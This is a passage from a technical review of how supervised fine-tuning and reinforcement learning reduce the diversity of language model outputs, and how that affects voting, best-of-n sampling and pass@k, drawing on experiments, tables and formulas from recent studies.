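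Their measurements support this for 12 of the 15 tasks, where the final Think model's average embedding distance was 0.118 both with and without reasoning. But on the three summarisation tasks, removing reasoning doubled the distance from 0.115 to 0.237, about two thirds of the base model's 0.361. It also made the summaries worse. For one set of news articles, a judge model preferred the Think model's summaries to the reference summaries 98% of the time with reasoning, but only 50% without it. Some of the recovered diversity may therefore be variety among poor summaries.

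Reasoning had a clearer effect on diversity in a study of board games. Sha, Tan and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *When Reasoning Narrows the Move*, had the small model Qwen3-8B and fine-tuned versions of it play tic-tac-toe and three variants. They sampled eight moves per position and measured their entropy. Reasoning lowered the entropy in 21 of 24 comparisons, often without improving accuracy. In the other three, the moves barely varied even without reasoning. The researchers suggest that a model may begin with a slight preference for one of several equally good moves, which its reasoning then reinforces.

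### Fewer mistakes, or fewer correct answers to choose from?

A model that stops making mistakes becomes less diverse without losing anything useful. Karouzos and colleagues separated this harmless loss from real narrowing on six tasks with checkable answers. They measured embedding distance among all 16 answers to a prompt, then among only the correct ones. To calculate the share of the loss that is real narrowing, they divided the fall in distance among correct answers by the fall among all answers.

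They put this share at 83% for IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and at 57% to 64% for the three math tasks. They put it at 38% for MBPP and less than 10% for HumanEval, which are both sets of programming problems. The next table applies the same division to their measurements for the base model and the final Instruct model.

| Task | Distance among all answers | Distance among correct answers | Real narrowing |
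|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% |
| MATH-Algebra | 0.146 → 0.057 | 0.119 → 0.057 | 70% |
| GSM8K | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% |
| MBPP | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% |
| MATH-Geometry | 0.198 → 0.101 | 0.145 → 0.087 | 60% |
| HumanEval | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% |

The results broadly agree except on MBPP, where the published 38% looks like the harmless share of the diversity loss. Measurements of the final Think model put real narrowing at 65% on that task. The structure of correct MBPP programs also suggests substantial narrowing. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average difference between their syntax trees fell from 0.93 in the base model to 0.59 in the final Think model, compared with a drop from 0.59 to 0.53 on HumanEval.

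The HumanEval figure is the least certain. A problem counts towards the correct-only measure only if the model solved it at least twice in 16 attempts, so the comparison covers different problems for different models. The base model rarely solved HumanEval problems, so it has few correct answers to compare.

Narrowing among correct answers is not always harmful either. If a model solves a problem every time, a second method adds nothing to its pass@k on that problem. The loss matters if the missing method was the only one that worked on some harder problem, and embedding distances cannot show whether it was. The loss also matters when people want variety for its own sake. On PRISM, a set of prompts that includes contested topics, the final Think model kept 22% of the base model's diversity. Its stories had also become more alike, yet a judge model preferred them to the base model's 97% of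 the time.

In board games, a computer can work out exactly how much diversity a player must give up to play well. Suppose a position has n legal moves, of which k are best, and a model chooses one of the best moves with probability p. Sha and colleagues calculate the highest possible entropy of its moves as

$$H_{\max}=h(p)+p\log_2 k+(1-p)\log_2(n-k),$$

where h(p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no choice with probability p. With six legal moves, three of them best, random play has an entropy of 2.58 bits and perfect play can still have 1.58. Learning to play perfectly therefore costs one bit. A model that always makes the same best move has given up another 1.58 bits for no gain in accuracy.

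In most of the models in this study, diversity fell well below the maximum within the first few epochs of ordinary supervised fine-tuning, before the models had become accurate. Much of the loss was therefore unnecessary for the accuracy they had reached.

### Why imitation narrows a model

SFT uses the same cross-entropy loss as pre-training, which is −log p when the model gives the example's token probability p. Any other token counts as a mistake, even if it is equally good. Each update raises the score of the example's token and lowers the scores of all other tokens in proportion to their current probabilities, so the most likely alternative's score falls the most.

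The loss keeps falling until p, the probability of the example's token, reaches 1. If p is 60%, the model will already choose that token at temperature 0. Raising p to 99% doesn't change the choice but cuts the loss from 0.51 to 0.01. Training can therefore keep making a model more confident after its accuracy has levelled off. In question-answering experiments, *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) found that the average log probability of a model's answers often rose from epoch to epoch while their quality fell.

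Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*, measured how fine-tuning affects repeated sampling. They trained the base model Llama-3-8B on 12,000 competition math problems to give answers without reasoning. Between the first and fourth epochs, pass@256 fell from 65.2% to 44.5%, even as pass@1 rose from 4.4% to 7.4%. The model became steadily more confident in its most likely answers, though only a small fraction of its confident answers were correct.

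Easy examples did the most harm. Near the end of the first epoch, Chen, Raventós and colleagues estimated how further training on problems of each difficulty would affect success over many samples, and found that more training on the easiest problems would reduce it.

Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, attribute the loss of diversity during supervised fine-tuning to the model neglecting rare patterns in the fine-tuning data and forgetting some of the variety it learned in pre-training. Better coverage of the fine-tuning data would address only the first problem, since those data may lack much of what the base model could produce.

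However, training a model to imitate data does not have to reduce its diversity. The training loss is lowest when the model reproduces the distribution of the data, including its variety. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measure diversity by the chance that two answers to the same prompt match. They prove that this chance differs between model and data by at most the square root of the KL divergence. If the divergence is 0.01, the two chances differ by at most ten percentage points. For long answers, the divergence can easily exceed 1, which makes the bound uninformative.

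They also fine-tuned four small models on people's survey answers. Before this training, three of the four typically repeated themselves 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as the people surveyed. With enough data, all four came close to the human level. On programming problems, some models began with more varied solutions than human programmers and others with less varied ones, and fine-tuning moved both groups towards the human level. These datasets contain many people's answers to the same question, so they give a model much more variety to imitate than a set of worked solutions by one or two teachers.

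Sha and colleagues tested this with two versions of the training data that had the same positions and number of examples. One repeated a single best move for each position, while the other included all the best moves. Models trained on all the best moves stayed more diverse. When they reasoned before moving, they were also about as accurate on the training positions as models trained on one move per position. Without reasoning, they were often less accurate.

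### Larger models and annotation-anchored training

Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, ran a similar test with stories. They fine-tuned a 2.5-billion-parameter model on sets of about 200,000 stories that covered 5, 14 or 48 topics. When the training stories covered fewer topics, the model wrote about fewer topics. This test provides causal evidence, which the Olmo 3 comparison lacks, but it concerns the subjects of stories, not ways of solving problems.

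Springer and colleagues also found that the loss of diversity can grow with model size. They asked Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models of up to 72 billion parameters for stories, and had another model label features such as the main character's name, the location and the genre. Larger base models wrote more varied stories, while larger instruction-tuned models wrote less varied ones. They argue that a larger model fits the fine-tuning data more closely and so picks up more of the data's narrowness. The instruction-tuned models had also been through preference tuning, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of SFT.

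The trend was less regular in their own models, which had only SFT after pre-training. The gap in story entropy between the base and fine-tuned models was 1.38 at 0.6 billion parameters, 1.83 at 1 billion and 1.68 at 2.5 billion.

To avoid the loss, Springer and colleagues propose *annotation-anchored training*, which separates the choice of what to write about from the skill of writing it:

1. During pre-training, short tags precede each passage and describe its content, such as its topic, setting and characters. The model learns to predict both the tags and the text.
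2. During SFT, each example answer also has tags, but the loss almost entirely ignores them. The model learns to write a good answer that fits the tags, while its range of tags stays close to what it learned in pre-training.
3. When answering, the model first samples tags and then writes an answer to match.

At 2.5 billion parameters, story entropy was 8.56 for the base model, 6.88 after ordinary SFT and 8.30 with the new method, which therefore recovered about 85% of the entropy lost in ordinary SFT. It recovered 73% at 0.6 billion parameters and 56% at 1 billion. The new method's GSM8K accuracy stayed within about a point of ordinary SFT's at every size.

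The method requires tags from pre-training onwards. When Springer and colleagues added them only during SFT, diversity stayed close to that of ordinary SFT, so developers cannot apply the method to an existing base model through SFT alone. Springer and colleagues suggest that tags for math could describe a proof strategy or key idea, but they have not tested this.

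## Do less diverse models gain less from best-of-n and voting?

Models with less varied answers usually gain less from extra samples, but many still reach better final scores because their single-answer accuracy is higher. The *gain* is the improvement over a single answer, and the *level* is the score after best-of-n or voting. Someone choosing between two models cares about the level, but the claim that diversity matters is about the gain. The most informative experiments hold single-answer accuracy fixed, so any difference in level is also a difference in gain.

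### Equal accuracy, different numbers of methods

Lee and colleagues came closest to varying only the number of solution methods. They used 469 problems from the training set of MATH, a collection of competition problems, and kept only those with at least three workable methods. They used GPT-5.2 to propose the methods and check that they were distinct, and a small model, Qwen3-4B, to confirm that each could lead to the right answer.

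The researchers then told a model which method to use and had it write many solutions with each. From these they built sets of 4, 8 or 16 solutions that used one, two or four methods. They picked the methods at random, so a single solution had the same average chance of being correct in every kind of set. For best-of-n, a 7-billion-parameter reward model scored each step, and the researchers chose the solution whose lowest step score was highest. The table gives the percentage of problems solved with sets of 16 solutions.

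| Model | Selection | One method | Two methods | Four methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Voting | 58.1 | 62.9 | 64.9 |
| | Best-of-16 | 67.0 | 70.9 | 72.7 |
| | Pass@16 | 81.7 | 84.6 | 86.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Voting | 45.0 | 51.4 | 57.4 |
| | Best-of-16 | 46.5 | 51.4 | 54.9 |
| | Pass@16 | 69.3 | 74.1 | 77.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Voting | 65.2 | 69.6 | 71.6 |
| | Best-of-16 | 72.6 | 76.3 | 78.8 |
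| | Pass@16 | 83.9 | 87.3 | 89.2 |

Using four methods instead of one added 4.5 to 12.4 points, a statistically significant improvement at every set size. It also reduced the number of samples needed. With Llama, voting over four solutions by four methods solved 45.6% of the problems, about as many as voting over 16 solutions by one method.

If methods differ in how often they work, splitting attempts evenly among them always gives a higher pass@k than picking one at random and using it for every attempt. Suppose each attempt succeeds 80% of the time with one method and 20% with another. A model that picks one method at random for all four attempts solves the problem 79.4% of the time. With two attempts at each, it succeeds 97.4% of the time, because it never spends every attempt on the weak method. If it always used the better method, it would succeed 99.8% of the time.

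The experiment therefore measures how much a model loses by committing to a *random* method. A model that narrowed during training may have settled on methods that work well for it, and so may lose less than these figures suggest. The experiment does show that varying the method can cause larger gains when accuracy is fixed.

The improvement was smaller when GPT-4o-mini generated the methods itself. With 16 solutions, going from one method to four raised voting accuracy from 67.4% to 69.8%, best-of-16 from 74.6% to 75.8% (not statistically significant), and pass@16 from 84.6% to 86.7%. Single-method sets scored higher with GPT-4o-mini's methods than with GPT-5.2's, which suggests that GPT-4o-mini tended to generate methods it could already use.

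Many problems also allow few different methods. The same filter kept 49% of OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad-level problems, and 33% of the MATH training set, but only 9 of the 1,319 GSM8K test problems. The filter removes problems with very short solutions, so it probably undercounts easy problems that have several methods. Many diversity experiments rely on GSM8K, but it is still a poor benchmark for measuring the benefits of varied methods.

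Lee and colleagues also explain why the usual measures mostly capture phrasing. Correct solutions to a problem tend to restate the same conditions, set up the same quantities and present the answer in the same way. In their human-labelled problems, the median word overlap between correct solutions was 61%. Word overlap and embedding distance were much worse at identifying methods when solutions shared a lot of this material. Counting distinct equations or comparing solutions step by step did not fix this. They instead have GPT-5.2 group solutions by method, and it disagreed with the annotators on only 2 of the 64 pairs on which the annotators agreed with one another.

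A second method helps only if the model can carry it out. To test this, the researchers fine-tuned two copies of Qwen3-4B to write three solutions in one response. One copy learned from examples that used three different methods, and the other from examples that presented one method in three formats. When asked for a single solution, the two copies were about equally accurate, at 69.0% and 68.3%.

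When asked for three, the copy trained on several methods was 11.7 points more accurate on problems whose alternative methods Qwen3-4B could already carry out. On 30 problems whose alternatives only a stronger model could carry out, its advantage was 3.5 points, and the confidence interval included zero.

In this second experiment, the model writes three solutions in one response and can use the first to check the others, so the experiment tests repeated sampling only indirectly. On OlympiadBench, training on several methods raised the average accuracy of the three solutions from 55.5% to 67.6%, but the share of problems with at least one correct solution rose only from 65.8% to 69.8%. Training therefore mostly made solutions more reliable and added few newly solved problems.

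### Averaging the weights of two checkpoints

Dang and colleagues tried to restore diversity in models that had lost it during ordinary fine-tuning. They adapted WiSE-FT, a 2022 technique for making fine-tuned models more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of data. It averages the weights, the numbers that training adjusts, of two versions of a model:

$$w = \tfrac12\, w_{\text{early}} + \tfrac12\, w_{\text{late}}.$$

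The early version comes from the end of the first epoch of SFT, when answers still vary, and the late version from the end of training, when single answers are most accurate. The result is one model, so running it takes no more compute than running either version.

In the main experiments, the researchers fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B and the even smaller Qwen-2.5-0.5B for 10 epochs on rephrased math problems. The averaged models had a higher pass@1 than the late versions and a higher pass@k than the early ones. On MATH500, a 500-problem test set, the averaged Gemma model did 5 to 7% better than the late version when a vote or a reward model selected the answer.

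The averaged model's advantage on MATH500 grew with the number of samples, so it gained more from selection. But averaging also made single answers more accurate, so diversity was not the only thing that changed.

Raising the temperature helped less than averaging. The researchers sampled from versions of the model saved throughout training, at temperatures from 0.7 to 1.6. Higher temperatures improved pass@k, but never to the level of the final averaged model, because they also made each answer less accurate. Min-p sampling, which excludes very unlikely tokens, had the same trade-off.

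The damage was milder in a more typical reasoning model. Dang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for five epochs on about 114,000 math, science and coding questions with answers by DeepSeek-R1, then tested it on the 2024 AIME, a US mathematics competition. Its answers became less diverse, and pass@k began to improve more slowly than pass@1, but it never fell. Averaging the final version with the one from the third epoch still raised both pass@1 and pass@k.

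Dang and colleagues then continued training with GRPO from three starting models: the averaged model, the late version, and an early version chosen for its high pass@4. The averaged model reached a higher pass@1 than the others with less data. The early version came second, and the late version improved slowly, which they attribute to poor coverage. The averaged model started with both a high pass@1 and a high pass@k, so the comparison does not separate their contributions.

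### A training loss that spares the alternatives

Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, had already changed diversity while leaving single-answer quality almost untouched. Their method, GEM, replaces the cross-entropy loss in SFT. Where cross-entropy lowers each alternative token's score in proportion to its probability, GEM lowers it in proportion to

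$$q(j)=\frac{f(j)^{1/\beta}}{\sum_i f(i)^{1/\beta}},$$

where f(j) is the model's probability for token j and β is a setting between 0 and 1. With β = 1, GEM gives the same updates as cross-entropy. Smaller values concentrate the updates on the model's most likely tokens and protect the rare ones.

Suppose the model gives the example's token a probability of 90%, one alternative 9% and another 1%. With β = 0.7, the value Li and colleagues used, GEM pushes the 9% alternative down about two fifths as hard as cross-entropy does, and the 1% alternative about a sixth as hard. In theory, the trained model's distribution is the data's distribution raised to the power β and rescaled to sum to 1. If only two continuations appear in the data, one 20% of the time and the other 80%, the model would give the less common one a probability of 27%.

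The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on about 61,000 prompts with answers by other models. Average token entropy was 0.76 with GEM and 0.42 with cross-entropy.

| Test | Cross-entropy | GEM |
|---|---|---|
| Chat, one answer (win rate against GPT-4) | 24.5% | 24.9% |
| Chat, best-of-32 (win rate against GPT-4) | 47.3% | 50.4% |
| HumanEval, pass@1 | 32.7% | 32.6% |
| HumanEval, pass@100 | 75.5% | 82.5% |
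| GSM8K, most likely answer | 49.7% | 51.3% |
| GSM8K, vote over 16 answers | 67.3% | 69.5% |
| GSM8K, pass@16 | 88.8% | 91.1% |

On the chat and programming tests, GEM matched cross-entropy with about half as many samples. On chat, lowering β from 1 to 0.7 raised the best-of-32 win rate from 47.5% to 50.4%, while the win rate with one answer stayed between 24.7% and 24.9%. Both win rates fell slightly at β = 0.6.

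This is good evidence that the change in the loss caused the larger gain, but not that more varied methods caused it, because the researchers measured token entropy and differences in wording and meaning, not how many ways the model could solve a problem. In the chat test, the same reward model selected the answers and scored them for the win rate, so an answer it overrated would have counted as an improvement. The HumanEval result does not have this weakness, because running the code determined whether an answer was correct.

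The GSM8K result is only weak evidence that GEM gains more from voting. Voting added 18.2 points with GEM and 17.6 with cross-entropy, which is hardly a difference. GEM finished 2.2 points ahead after the vote, but it was already 1.6 points ahead when each model gave its most likely answer.

### A model that starts higher has less left to gain

A small difference in starting accuracy accounted for most of GEM's advantage in voting. The difference can be much larger between a base model and a heavily trained one. Suppose one model has a 30% chance of solving each problem in a test on each attempt, and another has an 80% chance. With eight attempts per problem, the first solves 94% of the problems and the second nearly 100%. The first gains 64 points and the second only 20, but the second is better at any number of attempts.

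Reinforcement learning had a similar effect in experiments by Lee and colleagues. After they trained the base model Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO, the average number of distinct methods in samples of 16 correct solutions to MATH problems fell from 2.30 to 1.79. On OlympiadBench, pass@1 rose from 15.2% to 27.8% and pass@32 from 60.3% to 64.4%, so the gain from drawing 32 samples instead of one shrank from 45 percentage points to 37.

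Dividing the gain by the failures that remained after one answer adjusts for the higher start. Extra samples removed 53% of these failures before training and 51% after it. For the 7-billion-parameter version, the figures were 59% and 55%. Most of the shrinkage is therefore expected from the higher starting point, although this adjustment is crude because the failures that remain after training are probably on harder problems.

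Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, looked for the fall in pass@k that others had reported. They compared three models trained by reinforcement learning with their shared starting model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already learned from a stronger model's solutions. They also compared s1.1-7B, which had further SFT on reasoning examples, with its own starting model. The table gives the change in percentage points as pass@1 / pass@10.

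| Model | Further training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3 | Reinforcement learning | +1.5 / +1.5 | −1.0 / +1.4 | −0.9 / +0.4 |
| DeepScaleR | Reinforcement learning | +9.0 / +0.2 | +4.4 / +2.2 | +6.1 / −1.7 |
| II-Thought | Reinforcement learning | +2.5 / −3.6 | +0.8 / +1.2 | +6.3 / +0.2 |
| s1.1-7B | SFT | +5.7 / +13.5 | +11.9 / +10.4 | +5.8 / +9.7 |

After reinforcement learning, pass@10 rose in seven of nine comparisons, so Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that diversity did not consistently collapse. They also say pass@k fell only when pass@1 did, but their figures include two exceptions, II-Thought on AIME 2024 and DeepScaleR on AMC 2023. Both drops are small. AIME 2024 has 30 problems and AMC 2023 has 40, so one problem is worth 3.3 points on the first and 2.5 on the second. In the same study, changing only the random seed produced standard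 deviations of 5 to 15 points in pass@1 on such small tests.

The results are strong evidence against a large, general fall in pass@10, and s1.1-7B shows that SFT can raise pass@1 and pass@10 together. They are much weaker evidence about the gain from drawing more samples. For DeepScaleR and II-Thought, pass@10 rose by less than pass@1 in five of six comparisons, so the gain from the nine extra samples shrank. The researchers did not measure how the answers differed, and ten samples are too few to detect losses on problems that a model solves once in a thousand attempts.

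Karouzos and colleagues compared two Olmo 3 models with about the same starting accuracy, which keeps that accuracy from confounding the comparison. The Think model with its reasoning switched off and the RL-Zero model trained on math both solved about 49% of the algebra problems with one answer. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as diverse in meaning, and voting improved its accuracy by 15%, compared with 7% for the Think model.

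So diversity predicted the gain even when both models had equal room to improve. But this comparison covers only two models, which were trained very differently, and one of them was run without the reasoning it had been trained to use. Diversity among correct solutions also can't directly help a vote, since a vote counts only final answers.

### Open-ended text

Explanations, advice and stories have no final answers for voting to count. *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale* (Ahmed and Elafifi, 2026) adapts voting to such text by using embeddings to group a model's responses by meaning. The method returns the most central response from the largest group. On math problems, it groups the final answers and returns the most common one.

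With Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, voting over 32 samples raised accuracy on 200 MATH-500 problems from 59% to 67.5%. On 120 open-ended prompts, voting over 64 samples raised the average score from a judge model by only 0.24 points out of 10. Two other small models had similar results, and the largest open-ended improvement among the three was 0.30 points. On questions with long factual answers, voting did not measurably improve or worsen the Qwen model's results.

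The researchers attribute this to a lack of variety. For the median open-ended prompt, 97% of the tuned model's responses were grouped together as having the same meaning, compared with 38% for its base model. All 64 responses to "Should I buy a horse?" opened the same way and differed only in the considerations they listed. The measure probably overstates the similarity, because it can group responses that share a template but differ in content.

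More variety did not produce better answers. Raising the temperature to 1.5 lowered the score by 0.81 points and voting recovered only 0.17, so the result was 0.64 points worse than a single response at the normal temperature.

Voting over the base model's responses also failed to match the tuned model. On a separate set of 40 prompts, voting raised the base model's score by 0.67, from 5.53 to 6.20, but a single response from the tuned model scored 7.75. Ahmed and Elafifi caution that the base model received the prompts without a chat format, so the judge may have marked it down partly for style. Unless style explains most of the gap, the more diverse base model gained more from voting but still produced worse responses.

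The selection rule may matter as much as the samples. Voting picks the most typical response, which may not be the best one. In the chat test by Li and colleagues, when a reward model picked from 32 responses instead, the less diverse model's win rate rose from 24.5% to 47.3%. That figure depends on the reward model's own scores, but it suggests that responses with much the same meaning can still differ in quality. Best-of-n may therefore help more on open-ended text than the small gains from voting suggest.

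### How much does selection add to reasoning models?

Models trained to reason before answering can gain very little from voting on problems they already solve reliably. In the Olmo 3 experiments, voting over 16 answers improved the Think model's GSM8K accuracy by 0.4%, compared with 24% for the base model and 22 to 26% for the RL-Zero models. Even with voting, the base model would rise from 56% to at most about 80%, below the 93% the Think model reaches with one answer.

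Better selection could not have helped the Think model much on GSM8K either. Karouzos and colleagues report a pass@16 of 94 to 97% for every model, so a perfect verifier would have added at most about four points to the Think model's accuracy. GSM8K is too easy to show how much selection would help such a model on harder problems. On TruthfulQA, whose questions are designed to elicit common misconceptions, voting made every model less accurate because the misconception was often the most common answer.

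Reasoning can also make a model's remaining mistakes more alike, which makes voting less reliable. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared the same models with reasoning on and off, using almost 75,000 samples from five benchmarks. In all ten comparisons, two randomly chosen wrong answers were more likely to match with reasoning on. Nine comparisons were still possible using only problems that both modes got wrong, and the result held in all nine, so better accuracy alone doesn't explain it.

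Giving more weight to confident answers did not solve this problem. Althoubi tried 280 combinations of weighting method, model and dataset, and none beat plain voting after correction for the number of tests. Bahuguna tested small models on graduate-level science questions and similarly found that two practical rules for choosing the number of votes per question, based on agreement and entropy, changed accuracy by no more than 0.2 points compared with always using 64 votes. Choosing the best number for each question in hindsight would have raised accuracy by 14 to 17 points over a single answer.

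Voting also helps models that answer questions about images less when their samples are more alike. *Diversity Matters* (2026) covers seven such models on six datasets, with 16 samples per question. Smaller models gave more varied answers and gained more, while large or heavily optimised ones gained very little. Model size and training affect accuracy as well as diversity, so this pattern alone does not show that diversity caused the difference.

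Another way to get different answers is to ask a second model. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) examines this with three open reasoning models on competition math. Replacing some of a weaker model's majority answers with another model's could improve the weaker model's accuracy, but the comparisons did not show any advantage over using the more accurate model alone.

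## Why would reinforcement learning need variety in its starting model?

Unlike best-of-n and voting, reinforcement learning changes the model, but it learns only from attempts the model produces. Under a pass-or-fail reward, it needs some attempts at the same problem to pass and others to fail. A starting model that always solves some problems and never solves the rest therefore gives it nothing to learn from, whatever the model's average accuracy.

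### One GRPO update

A GRPO update on one problem has four steps:

1. The model samples a group of G attempts.
2. A program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the attempt's *advantage*:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

4. Training raises the probability of every token in attempts with a positive advantage and lowers it in attempts with a negative one, in proportion to the advantage.

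If one attempt in a group of eight passes, its advantage is 2.65 and each failure's is −0.38, so a rare success is strongly reinforced. If four pass, each success has an advantage of 1 and each failure −1. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so the reward produces no update. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) train with groups of eight and discard any problem where all eight attempts get the same reward.

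If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, all G attempts pass with probability $p^G$ and all fail with probability $(1-p)^G$. The chance of a mixed group is therefore

$$1-p^G-(1-p)^G.$$

| Success rate per attempt | Mixed groups, G = 8 | Mixed groups, G = 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 6% |
| 1% | 8% | 47% |
| 5% | 34% | 96% |
| 25% | 90% | nearly 100% |
| 50% | 99% | nearly 100% |
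| 95% | 34% | 96% |

If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, about one in 125 groups of eight attempts will contain both correct and incorrect answers. Larger groups are more likely to contain both, but each group takes more compute.

The formula equals pass@G minus the chance that all G attempts pass, so, like pass@k, it depends on how success rates vary between problems. Suppose two models each average 25% accuracy. One has a 25% chance of solving each training problem, so 90% of its groups of eight are mixed. The other always solves a quarter of the problems and never solves the rest, so none of its groups are mixed and GRPO cannot improve it on these problems. For a given average accuracy, the share of mixed groups is highest when the success rate is the same on every problem.

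GRPO needs sampled solutions that vary in outcome. Eight correct solutions by eight different methods give it no training signal, while eight nearly identical solutions do if an arithmetic slip makes one of them wrong. Variety in method helps indirectly, if a less common method sometimes works on a problem where the usual one always fails. The choice of training problems matters just as much, because a model that always solves its training problems needs harder problems rather than more varied answers.

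The formula also treats each problem separately. But the model uses the same weights for every problem, so what it learns on one can raise its success rate on another that it had never solved. A problem with no mixed groups at the start is therefore harder to learn, but the model may still come to solve it.

### With a penalty, correct answers keep their relative odds

Even if training gets enough mixed groups, it does not make the correct answers more varied. Many forms of reinforcement learning include a penalty for moving away from the starting model $\pi_0$. Training then maximises

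$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

where β sets the strength of the penalty and the KL divergence is averaged over the trained model's answers. The best possible distribution is the starting one, reweighted by reward:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},$$

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof. Substituting this formula into the objective gives $J(\pi)=\beta[\log Z-\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)]$, which is largest when the divergence is zero, and that happens only when π equals π*.

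Under a pass-or-fail reward, the optimum multiplies the probability of every correct answer to a problem by the same factor. Suppose a model solves a problem by one method 30% of the time and by a second method 3% of the time, and fails otherwise. With β = 0.25, the optimum gives the first method a probability of 87.7%, the second 8.8% and failure 3.6%. Accuracy rises from 33% to 96%, but the first method is still ten times as common as the second.

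A third method with a starting probability of zero would stay at zero. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) derives the same two properties for an agent that moves between states. Options with the same reward keep their relative odds, and moves that the reference model never makes stay excluded, because giving them any probability would make the penalty infinite. Language models give every token some probability, so in practice no answer is impossible. But with β = 0.25, no answer can become more than 55 times as likely, so one that starts at one in a billion remains very unlikely.

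This optimum multiplies the odds of success on every problem by $e^{1/\beta}$, so the success rate p rises on every problem that the model sometimes solves, and pass@k rises with it. When pass@k falls after reinforcement learning, as it sometimes does, the cause must be a missing penalty or a failure to reach the optimum. The gains are uneven, however: by Dymetman's formula, a β of 0.23 raises a success rate of 10% to 90%, but raises one of 0.01% to only about 0.8%.

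### Without a penalty, one strategy can crowd out the others

Cui and colleagues set the penalty to zero by default, and Dymetman notes that other researchers have also argued for dropping it. Without the penalty, the objective has no unique optimum. A model that always gives the same correct answer and one that spreads its probability over a thousand correct answers both earn a reward of 1, so the outcome depends on the course of training.

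Dang and colleagues analysed that process in a *bandit*, a simple model of repeated choice in which each option has its own reward. In theirs, several good strategies each have a reward of 1 and one bad strategy has a reward of 0. Training adjusts a score for each strategy, and a higher score makes a strategy more likely to be chosen. They prove that the probability of a single good strategy eventually approaches 1 if the training steps are small enough and there is no penalty. This holds for both GRPO and REINFORCE, an older algorithm that uses the reward itself instead of the advantage.

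A strategy that is sampled slightly more often than another tends to extend its lead. Suppose that five of eight attempts use strategy A and pass, two use strategy B and pass, and one fails. Each success has the same advantage, 0.38, but A's score rises two and a half times as much as B's because A appeared more often. A is then more likely to dominate the next group too. The two strategies are equally good, so if they start out equally likely, chance decides which one comes to dominate.

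The theorem gives no timescale for the collapse. In GRPO, the scores change only after mixed groups, which become rare as the bad strategy disappears, so a real training run might end long before the collapse is complete. The collapse also does no harm within the bandit, because the surviving strategy always works. It would matter if another problem required one of the abandoned strategies, but the bandit contains only one problem.

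Dang and colleagues also prove that if REINFORCE with a KL penalty settles on a final distribution, the good strategies keep their initial relative odds. They say this explains why a diverse starting model is critical for generalisation. The proof supports the narrower conclusion that, in this setting, training never makes the mix of good strategies more even than it was.

### A weak penalty may not be enough

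In principle, even a very weak penalty should prevent this collapse. As β approaches zero, the optimum approaches the starting model restricted to its correct answers, which Dymetman calls the *filtered model*. The filtered model is closer to the starting model than any other distribution that produces only correct answers.

A real model may be unable to represent the filtered model exactly, because it would have to coordinate its probabilities at every point where correct answers diverge. Producing one correct answer every time is much easier. When β is small, accuracy matters more than variety, so training favours a more accurate model even if its answers vary less. In one of Dymetman's examples, one distribution is 93% correct and close to the filtered model, while another is 98% correct but puts 88% of its probability on a single answer. The second scores higher when β is below about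 0.06.

Dymetman demonstrates the effect with sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match, as they do in 9 of the 27 possible sequences. The trained model chooses each token using only the one before it, so it cannot copy the first token to the end unless the middle token is the same. With a penalty strength of β = 0.2, 97% of the probability was on the sequences 000, 111 and 222. At β = 0.1, 000 alone had 97%. Entropy fell from about 3.1 in the starting model to almost zero at the weakest penalties, whereas the filtered model's entropy was 2.0.

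The same restricted model could have come much closer to the filtered model, but only by being much less accurate. The closest version by one measure was correct only about 39% of the time, barely better than the starting model's 35%. The example shows a conflict between accuracy and variety in a model too limited to have both. Large language models are much more flexible, and nobody has measured how strongly the conflict applies to them. Greater flexibility may not be enough, because training with a weak penalty also collapsed in a version that could represent the filtered model exactly. Dymetman presents the general argument as a qualitative prediction, not a theorem.

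### The entropy law

Cui and colleagues approached the question from measurements. They trained 11 base models from four families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on math or programming problems. During each run they tracked token entropy H on the training problems and accuracy R on test problems. Entropy fell towards zero while accuracy rose and then levelled off. On average, the first 200 of 2,400 training steps accounted for 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy. They found that a simple curve fits each run:

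$$R=-a\,e^{H}+b.$$

The constants a and b are fitted separately for each model and kind of task, from more than 200 measurements. When entropy reaches zero, $e^H$ is 1, so the predicted limit on accuracy is b − a. Since $e^H$ is essentially the branching factor, under the law accuracy rises by a fixed amount each time the branching factor falls by one.

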